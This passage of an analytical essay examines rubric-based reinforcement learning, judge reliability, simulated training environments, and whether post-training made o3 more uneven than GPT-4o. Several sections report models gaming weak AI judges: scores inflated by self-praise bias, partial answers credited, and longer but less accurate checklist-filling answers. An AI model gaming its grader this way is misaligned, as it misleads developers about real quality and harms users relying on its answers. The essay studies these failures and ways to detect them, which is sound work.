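On the full HealthBench, training with rubrics beat training on plain scores by up to 31% in relative terms. But GPT-4o mini was the judge in both training and this test, so a model that had learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses would score well for that reason alone. On GPQA Diamond, which is multiple choice and needs no judge of quality, the advantage was 7%. The two tests cover different skills, so the difference between these figures doesn't measure how much the shared judge inflated the HealthBench result.

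To check whether a rising training score reflects better answers, researchers have to grade the same answers with a second judge. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o mini as judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much to run, also graded the model's answers to hard HealthBench questions. Both scores rose at first. Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o mini's climbed to 72%. By step 600 the two were about 44 points apart. A developer who watched only GPT-4o mini's score would have kept training for those last 360 steps, even though the model was getting worse by Claude's grading. In science, Claude's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%.

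Constant leniency by GPT-4o mini could explain the size of the gap, but not why one score rose while the other fell. As a remedy, Yang and colleagues left out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no trick would always raise the score. Late in training, this raised Claude's average score by up to 7 points in science and 2 in medicine, but the science score still fell 16 points from its peak.

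In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan alignment research. A version of Claude Opus did the final grading in place of a human expert.

| Skill | Grader in training | Gain according to Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Short stories | Claude Opus 4.1 | 39 points |
| Short stories | Qwen3-8B | About 3 points |
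| Research plans | Claude Opus 4.5 | 18 points |
| Research plans | Claude Haiku 4.5 | About 7 points |

Opus graded both training and evaluation for the two large gains, so they show how far training can raise Opus's scores, and another reader might see less improvement. A separate grader did confirm the two small gains, but only because the researchers kept checking with Opus and stopped training when its scores began to fall. They had more success fine-tuning the small story grader on Opus's written critiques, which recovered about 80% of the 39 points with up to 20 times fewer gradings from Opus. If this also works with human critics, a few experts could supervise much more training than they could grade themselves.

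Human judgments provide better evidence of real improvement. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), Goel, Hazra and colleagues extracted research goals and rubrics from published papers and trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write research plans. A frozen copy of the original model graded the plans. The researchers then asked 25 machine-learning experts to compare plans for 100 goals, allowing 45 minutes for each comparison.

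The experts preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time, although the average mark they gave rose only from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10. They found its plans sounder and better at meeting the requirements, but judged them more feasible only 36% of the time. The training grader probably missed problems with feasibility, since its marks for cost and effort improved during training while an outside model's got worse.

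The gains also carried over between subjects. A copy trained on medical papers improved by 15% on machine-learning goals when graded by three frontier models. Those grades agreed only weakly with the human experts' judgments of individual plans, so this result is less certain than the finding based on the experts' own preference.

### Better graders and incomplete rubrics

Using a stronger judge helps. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) examined the criteria that the training judge newly credited at each check, and counted a credit as wrong if three frontier models all rejected it. With GPT-4o mini as the medical judge, the share of wrong credits rose from 39% to 65% during training. With GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

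GPT-4o mini had seemed fairly reliable beforehand, agreeing with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria, so developers can be misled if they test a judge only before training. *Eat Your Precision* (2026), for example, compares candidate judges with three frontier models on 40 answers from a model that has not yet had rubric training. That test can't show how accurately a judge will grade answers once the model has been trained to score well with that judge.

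The judge wrongly gave credit when it accepted half of a two-part requirement, treated an implied point as stated, or accepted the right topic instead of the exact claim. In the acidosis example, the answer "use the standard formula and give about 150 units" deserves 0.37, but would get 0.74 if the judge treated the implied calculation as stated.

A good judge can't make up for an incomplete rubric, though. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B and had the frontier models compare its answers with the original model's. When the judges had the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also much longer, less accurate and less relevant. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, probably because listing the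 facts a good answer should include is much easier than listing every way an answer can mislead. Goel and colleagues capped their plans at 750 words, which may be one reason human readers still saw an improvement.

Using a second model as judge doesn't guarantee independence either. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately added known biases to a judge, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves. A small model trained on instruction following scored 23.7 on a test of that skill when the bonus was included and 33.3 when it wasn't. But on Arena-Hard, which also uses an AI judge, the model trained with the bonus scored higher, 10.5 to 8.5. The researchers suspect that the habits it learned happened to match that judge's preferences.

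### Timothy Lee's robots

Even with a perfect grader, a model trained in a simulated workplace can learn techniques that fail in a real one. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, compares these workplaces with the simulations used to train robots. The company Figure taught a virtual robot to walk, and the skill worked on a real robot without changes. Walking is much easier to teach this way than hammering a nail because, as one robotics executive told Lee's colleague, "the floor doesn't do anything". A hammering simulation has to reproduce the forces and friction between hand and hammer, and a small error can produce a technique that works only in the simulation.

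In Lee's view, programming and mathematics are like walking. A programming language follows the same rules in training as in use, and a proof that passes the checking program Lean will probably satisfy mathematicians too. Most white-collar work is more like hammering, because it involves other people, whose reactions are almost impossible to simulate. Lee therefore doubts that AI will massively disrupt other professions in 2027 or 2028.

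*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models in the role of the customer, using a customer-service test with 165 tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Most general-purpose simulators made the agent's job easier. GPT-4o, for instance, was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and wrote short messages 1% of the time, compared with 29% for people. More capable models were not reliably more realistic customers.

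The automatic reward was no more reliable. People considered the agent successful in 71% of the conversations that the reward marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in a third of those it marked as successes. A model trained on this reward would learn to pass a database check that its customers often disagreed with.

The people in this study were paid to play customers, and real customers may behave differently. The researchers also tested a finished agent rather than training one in the simulation. Their results show that simulated customers are inaccurate, but not how much skill a model trained with simulated customers would lose with real ones.

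### Adding more environments

The usual reply is that developers can keep adding training environments until the differences in skill stop mattering. *SPADE* (2026) describes a growing consensus that adding environments is the next frontier for training agents. Training GLM 4.6, an open model, for one pass through 1,000 of Mehta and colleagues' customer-support tasks raised its success rate on 150 new ones from 25.4% to 36.8%. Its scores on three outside benchmarks also rose by 4.5 to 7.4 points. *AgentMercury* (2026) reports that training a small model in automatically generated business settings improved its performance in seven of eight unfamiliar kinds of office work.

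These results show transfer from one simulation to another, which is necessary but not sufficient to answer Lee. One of Mehta and colleagues' outside benchmarks is the successor to the customer-service test whose simulated customers made it too easy. Their employer, Surge AI, supplies training environments, so it has an interest in the result.

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, estimated how much each addition helps. They measured error as −ln(success rate), and found that the part of it that more data can remove shrinks according to a power law:

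removable error ∝ D^(−α)

D is the amount of one kind of data. The exponent α was about 0.44 for distinct worlds, such as new apps or code repositories, roughly 0.26 for new tasks, and 0.11 for repeated attempts. Doubling the number of worlds therefore removes about 26% of the removable error, doubling the tasks about 16%, and doubling the attempts about 7%. Variety helps most, which the reply depends on, but halving the removable error still takes nearly five times as many worlds, and cutting it by 90% takes nearly 190 times as many.

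*Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites the environment builder Mechanize as saying that an engineer spends a week building each environment, which is meant to fix one failure seen in a frontier model. At that pace, one engineer would need more than seven years to go from 100 worlds to nearly 500. This resembles Epoch's "contingent" world, in which every gain takes work.

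A large laboratory can afford that, and models can now do much of the building. For *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro write 64 apps with more than 10,000 functions. They trained 849 models on various mixtures and found that as budgets grew, a variety of tools and databases became more useful than extra tasks. But they trained by imitation instead of reinforcement learning. They also avoided benchmarks where dealing with a user is a main difficulty, so their results don't cover the part of the job that Lee considers hardest to simulate.

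Simulations can also become more accurate. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) replaced a general language model with one trained to imitate software environments. Agents that practised with the trained model scored 3.0 and 7.2 points higher on two benchmarks. This result supports both sides, since it shows that accuracy matters and that developers can improve it.

So far, the evidence favours the reply for work with software, but the reply is untested for work with people. Adding thousands of simulated customers won't teach a model to handle impatience if they are all too polite. A fair test would be to train models in increasing numbers of simulated workplaces and measure how well each model serves real customers.

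### Telling a real gain from a pleased grader

An evaluator who can test a model during training should plot the training judge's score alongside one from a judge of a different model family, because a real gain raises both. Goel and colleagues saw the two scores diverge around step 120 and kept the version from step 100. Another warning sign is a judge that gives full marks too often. In one run in *OPD Before RL* (2026), all eight answers received full marks on 41.2% of prompts, so the rubric no longer distinguished good answers from better ones on those prompts.

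Mahmoud and colleagues offer a check that needs no second judge. They measured how closely the model's ordinary answers resembled those it wrote when given the rubric. The resemblance peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score, whereas the weak judges' scores kept rising almost until the end of training. The check requires the model's token probabilities, so it is mainly useful to developers.

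The most informative test of a finished model is a blind comparison in which people who do the work judge answers of similar length without a rubric. The evaluator should count false and irrelevant claims as well as the points covered. If answers have become more complete but less accurate, the model has probably learned to cover the items on a checklist.

Evaluators can also regrade old answers with stricter instructions. In *OPD Before RL*, a trained model's score fell from 0.83 to 0.42 when the judge had to quote evidence and ignore mere claims of correctness. Some of that drop may come from stricter marking in general. Regrading the original model's answers the same way would show how much of the improvement from training remains.

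When the work has an observable result, the evaluator should check that too. For example, a student can carry out a research plan, and a customer can report a week later whether their problem is fixed.

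## Judging the cause in frontier models

If a new frontier model is far better than its predecessor at coding but only slightly better at giving advice, reinforcement learning may be the reason, but laboratories changed other things at about the same time. Epoch AI notes that its label "reasoning model" covers three developments that arrived within a few months: more computing power for each answer, heavier reinforcement learning, and written-out reasoning. Outsiders can test only the finished models, which combine all three.

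### Rival explanations

New pretraining data can widen a gap before reinforcement learning begins. A laboratory that adds code and mathematics to the training text gets a base model that is already stronger at both. The chess games OpenAI added may have improved GPT-4's chess in the same way. Testing the two base models directly would show how much of the gap was already there. New fine-tuning data is harder to rule out as a cause because developers add it at about the same stage as the rewards, so doing so requires a supervised control like the one in the small-model experiments.

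Longer reasoning helps most with problems that a model can work through in steps, and does little for a question of taste. A developer could therefore widen the gap just by letting a model write more before it answers. Separating this from reinforcement learning requires four results, such as these invented scores on a mathematics test:

| | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10% | 15% |
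| After reinforcement learning | 20% | 75% |

The total gain is 65 points. If we count reinforcement learning first, it adds 10 points and longer reasoning adds the other 55. If we count longer reasoning first, it adds 5 and reinforcement learning adds 60. The order therefore determines which change gets credit for most of the gain. Each change increases the effect of the other, so there is no correct way to split the gain between them.

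Tools help most with the same skills. A model that can run code gets exact arithmetic and can test its own programs, but it has no tool for checking whether a condolence letter is tactless. An evaluator can test both model generations without tools, then again with identical tools.

Investment in coding is the hardest cause to isolate because it works through all the others, by paying for data, training tasks and engineers who fix particular failures. Code is both easy to check and commercially valuable, so separating the effect of checkable rewards from that of investment requires looking at skills with only one of these properties. If checkable rewards are widening the gaps, skills that are easy to check but that few customers pay for should pull ahead too. If investment is the cause, those skills should lag, and valuable skills that are hard to check should improve.

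Two results tentatively suggest that uneven skills depend more on where companies invest than on reinforcement learning itself. Progress on WeirdML did not speed up when reasoning models arrived, even though a program grades the answers. Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's models also had noticeably different profiles, even though both companies use reinforcement learning. But the two causes are hard to separate, because reinforcement learning at the frontier is not a single treatment. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, and choosing them is itself a decision about where to invest.

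### GPT-4o and o3

One public comparison removes some of the confusion. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The loss is the average −ln *p* penalty on text kept out of training, so a lower loss means better prediction. Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief science officer replied with the losses of Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

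Kaplan also gave capability scores for both companies' models, using Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. The often-repeated scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3 are therefore Anthropic's, and only the losses are OpenAI's. The fullest set of figures is in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
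| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies measure loss on different data and in different units, so Claude's lower numbers don't mean better prediction.

GPT-4o and o3 differ by 0.002 in loss and 22 points in capability. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and its score was 10 points higher. At that rate, a 0.002 reduction in loss would add roughly 0.7 points. Nearly all of the 22 points therefore seem to have come from something other than a generally better base model. Most of the gain, 15.5 points, was already present in o1, whose loss was the same as GPT-4o's.

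Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a minimum for a model's capabilities but no maximum. This matters for policy because Pachocki wants laboratories to agree on limits based partly on loss. Kaplan objects that developers would respond by training smaller base models and applying more reinforcement learning to them. If reinforcement learning makes models' skills more uneven, such a limit could increase that unevenness.

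Two base models can have equal losses without being equally good at everything. If 1% of the test text concerned one skill, a 0.2 drop in loss on that part would lower the average by only 0.002. A 0.2 drop would be a huge improvement, since the average loss fell by only about 0.23 between GPT-3.5 (roughly 0.99, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026) and GPT-6.2 Astra (0.761). The test text also comes from OpenAI's own codebase, according to Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), so new training data on chemistry might hardly change the loss.

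The comparison also includes the effects of everything that happened after pretraining. OpenAI states that it trained its o-series models with large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering. AI Futures Project, an outside group, guesses in *Making sense of OpenAI's models* that OpenAI combined this with fine-tuning on high-quality data. OpenAI named only broad sources for o3's data, such as the public internet and outside partners, and Stanford CRFM gave that disclosure a score of zero in its *OpenAI Transparency Report*. Anthropic also tested OpenAI's models in their public configurations, so the 22 points include whatever o3 gained by reasoning for longer than GPT-4o.

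### What the scores show about unevenness

The 22-point difference is a rise in overall level. Each score combines a model's performance across skills into one number, so we need results on individual tests to tell whether o3's skills are more uneven than GPT-4o's.

The most dramatic public result is from the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Willison (2024) quotes François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, as reporting 5% for GPT-4o and 75.7% for the version of o3 that OpenAI previewed in December 2024. Epoch's formula suggests that this rise reflects broad improvement rather than a spike in one skill. Entering 127 and 149 into its curve for ARC-AGI predicts a rise from 2% to 68%.

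The actual gain on ARC-AGI-1 was 4.1 in log-odds, slightly less than the 4.6 the formula predicts. A general improvement would therefore have been enough to produce this gain. The check is partly circular, because Epoch estimated its curves from benchmark scores like these. Also, Epoch's and Anthropic's versions of the index both put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, but Epoch's puts Claude Fable 5 at 162 and Anthropic's puts it at 169.9.

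The puzzle result has other problems as a test of cause. OpenAI had trained this o3 on the public training set for ARC-AGI-1, so part of the gain may reflect practice on the same kind of puzzle. The score also rose with computing power, from 75.7% to 87.5% with 172 times as much, a gain of 0.8 log-odds over about seven and a half doublings. At that rate, the rise from 5% to 75.7% would take 37 doublings, so extra computing power alone is an unlikely explanation. But going from almost no reasoning to some may raise the score far more than any later doubling of computing power.

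MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, has the opposite problem. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that GPT-4o scored 88.7% and that errors in the questions make it impossible to score much above 93%. A later model could therefore gain only about 4 points, however much more it knew. Comparing o3's results on the puzzles and MMLU would make it look as if the model had learned to reason but had learned almost no new facts, even if it had learned many.

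Both tests have fixed answers. HealthBench, the medical benchmark with criteria written by doctors, comes closer to work that is hard to grade. In OpenAI's own 2025 results, GPT-4o scored 32% and o3 scored 60%. A gain of 28 points makes it unlikely that only checkable skills improved. It doesn't show how much training on checkable rewards improves other skills, though, because OpenAI may have trained o3 on medical conversations too. Part of the gain may also come from more complete answers, which tend to score higher on rubrics.

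These results suggest that something OpenAI did after pretraining, probably including a great deal of reinforcement learning, made o3 much more capable than GPT-4o. But the three tests have different ceilings and graders, so they can't show whether the gap between checkable and open-ended skills grew or shrank.

### From one pair to nineteen models

A single pair of models may be unusual. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, looked for the same effect in 19 reasoning models whose parameters are public, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured each base model's loss himself and fitted

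predicted score = a + b × (base model's loss) + c × (release date)

where the score is Epoch's index. The coefficient c shows how fast scores rise when the base model's loss stays the same. It came to 6.9 points a year. The best open reasoning models were improving by 13.3 points a year overall, so roughly half of that pace (52%, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%) would remain if base models stopped improving.

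GPT-4o and o3 came out 11 months apart and differ by 22 points, more than three times Ivanov's annual rate. This is probably because o3 is a reasoning model and GPT-4o is not, whereas all 19 of Ivanov's models are reasoning models. The move to reasoning models evidently brought a much larger change than the releases that followed, at least among open models.

Release date is a proxy for everything that improved over those 18 months, including fine-tuning data and reasoning length, so c doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning alone. It also doesn't measure spread. A researcher could extend the method by fitting the equation separately to checkable tests and to tests that people grade. A larger c on the checkable tests would show that changes after pretraining were widening the gap.

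How much each cause contributes also depends on the year. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets OpenAI's losses as nearly flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 and concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. According to Cotra and Denain, the loss has been falling by 0.156 a year since February 2026, about seven times the earlier rate of 0.022. A gap that opened between two OpenAI models in 2025 is therefore more likely to have come from post-training than one that opened in late 2026, when the base models were also changing quickly.

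The curve itself is open to doubt. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, that the test text is small, and that Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Ord also objects that recent models train more heavily on code, which would lower a loss measured on code. If so, pretraining itself has favoured code, and some of the widening that people blame on reinforcement learning began in pretraining. Ivanov's results count against this explanation for open models, because his estimate barely changed when he measured loss on web pages instead of code.

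### Anthropic, Ord and Kapoor

People who disagree about frontier models' unevenness mostly accept that checkable skills are ahead, but they dispute what happens to other skills. A good way to compare their positions is to identify the results each would have failed to predict.

In *When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic essay from June 2026, Favaro and Clark describe coding and research skills as rising together. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks that Anthropic's staff gave it rose by 50 percentage points in six months, reaching 76% in May. Favaro and Clark concede that people are still better at research taste, such as knowing which problems matter. But they suggest that this may be one more thing that AI fails at for a while and then learns, as it did with explaining why a joke is funny.

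The tasks in that figure leave the method open, but their results can be checked. For example, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer asked Claude to investigate with very little guidance. Claude could reproduce the crash and confirm that its fix worked. Success at this kind of task doesn't show that Claude can judge which experiment is worth running, a judgment that can't be confirmed for months. Engineers may also have changed what they delegated during those six months.

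The results hardest to reconcile with this position come from METR's November judgement tasks, in which none of the evaluations that models designed met the standard. Favaro and Clark could reply that models haven't acquired this skill yet. They may be right, but unless they say when they expect models to acquire it, the same reply could explain any weakness.

*Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (Lambert, 2026), a podcast from September, discusses how far to trust such internal figures. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Denain, who leads Epoch AI's insights team, did not think the laboratories' published data were strong evidence that self-sustaining acceleration was imminent. OpenAI had reported that its researchers' spending on Codex, its coding agent, was doubling every month. Denain pointed out that the figures might leave out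 earlier work in ChatGPT, in which case part of the growth would only reflect researchers switching products.

Denain also said that unusual gains in pretraining efficiency could be an early warning visible only to insiders, but was unsure whether such gains were behind the recent alarm. Two months later, OpenAI published losses showing that its base models were improving at an accelerating rate, and Denain then helped to analyse them. The doubts about individual measurements were sound, but in September outsiders could see little public evidence of how fast base models were improving. This is a reason for them to be cautious about ruling out pretraining as a cause.

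Ord replies to Anthropic that gains do carry over to tasks nobody can verify, but notably less, and will probably level off at a lower point. The small-model experiments give this some support, since mathematics training usually raised other skills less than it raised mathematics. But his view would not have predicted the results at either extreme. Refusals of unanswerable questions nearly disappeared, which is a loss rather than a smaller gain. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, mathematics training raised a model's win rate in conversation far more than it raised mathematics, although the final rate depended heavily on the judge.

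The prediction of a lower plateau is harder to assess while scores are still rising. It differs from Anthropic's view on whether the delay between checkable and open-ended skills will grow. Suppose open-ended work reaches a 25% success rate eight months after comparable checkable work did. If it also reaches 50% and 75% about eight months late, it is behind but not on a lower plateau, as Favaro and Clark expect. If the delay grows to 14 months at 50% and the score never reaches 75%, open-ended work has a lower plateau, as Ord predicts. Telling the two apart requires testing several generations of models on the same open-ended tasks, with the same people grading all of them.

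*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. This fits Ord's view, because a transfer ratio below 1 widens the gap in log-odds for as long as the stronger skill improves. METR's judgement tasks show that the gap exists but not that it is growing, and o3's gain on HealthBench shows that performance on open-ended tasks is improving too.

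Models' skills vary more within verifiable work than a division between verifiable and open-ended work would predict. For example, anyone can check how many mugs in a photo have no steam, but models still get it wrong. Kapoor and colleagues also argue that human and organisational change will limit AI's effect on society more than capability will. This could be true whether models' skills were converging or diverging, so slow adoption in a profession isn't evidence that models are bad at its open-ended work.

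### A checklist for claims about cause

Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, writes that much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning. As a statement about overall capability, that is reasonable. Someone who went further and said that reinforcement learning had made o3 more uneven than GPT-4o would need good answers to these questions, which apply to any named model:

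1. Which skills are further apart, and in which sense? The scores of 127 and 149 can't help, because a single index has no spread.
2. Does the gap grow in both percentage points and log-odds, on tests where both models have room to improve? MMLU is no use for o3.
3. Did both models start from equally good base models? For GPT-4o and o3, the losses say roughly yes for code and very little about other subjects.
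4. What else did the developer change after pretraining? OpenAI hasn't disclosed o3's fine-tuning data in any detail.
5. Did both models have the same reasoning budget, tools and harness? GPT-4o and o3 did not reason for the same length of time.
6. Had either model practised on the test? The o3 that scored 75.7% had trained on public puzzles from the same benchmark.
7. Who graded the weaker skill, and would a judge from another company, or a person, agree?
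8. Did the weaker skill get worse, stay level or improve more slowly? Only the first suggests that training did damage.
9. Does the gap grow as reinforcement learning continues? Copies of o3 saved during training would show this, and only OpenAI could test them. A gap that is just as wide in the earliest copy has another cause.
10. What result would have counted against the claim? If its author would have credited reinforcement learning with a narrower gap too, then finding a wider one is no evidence about the cause.
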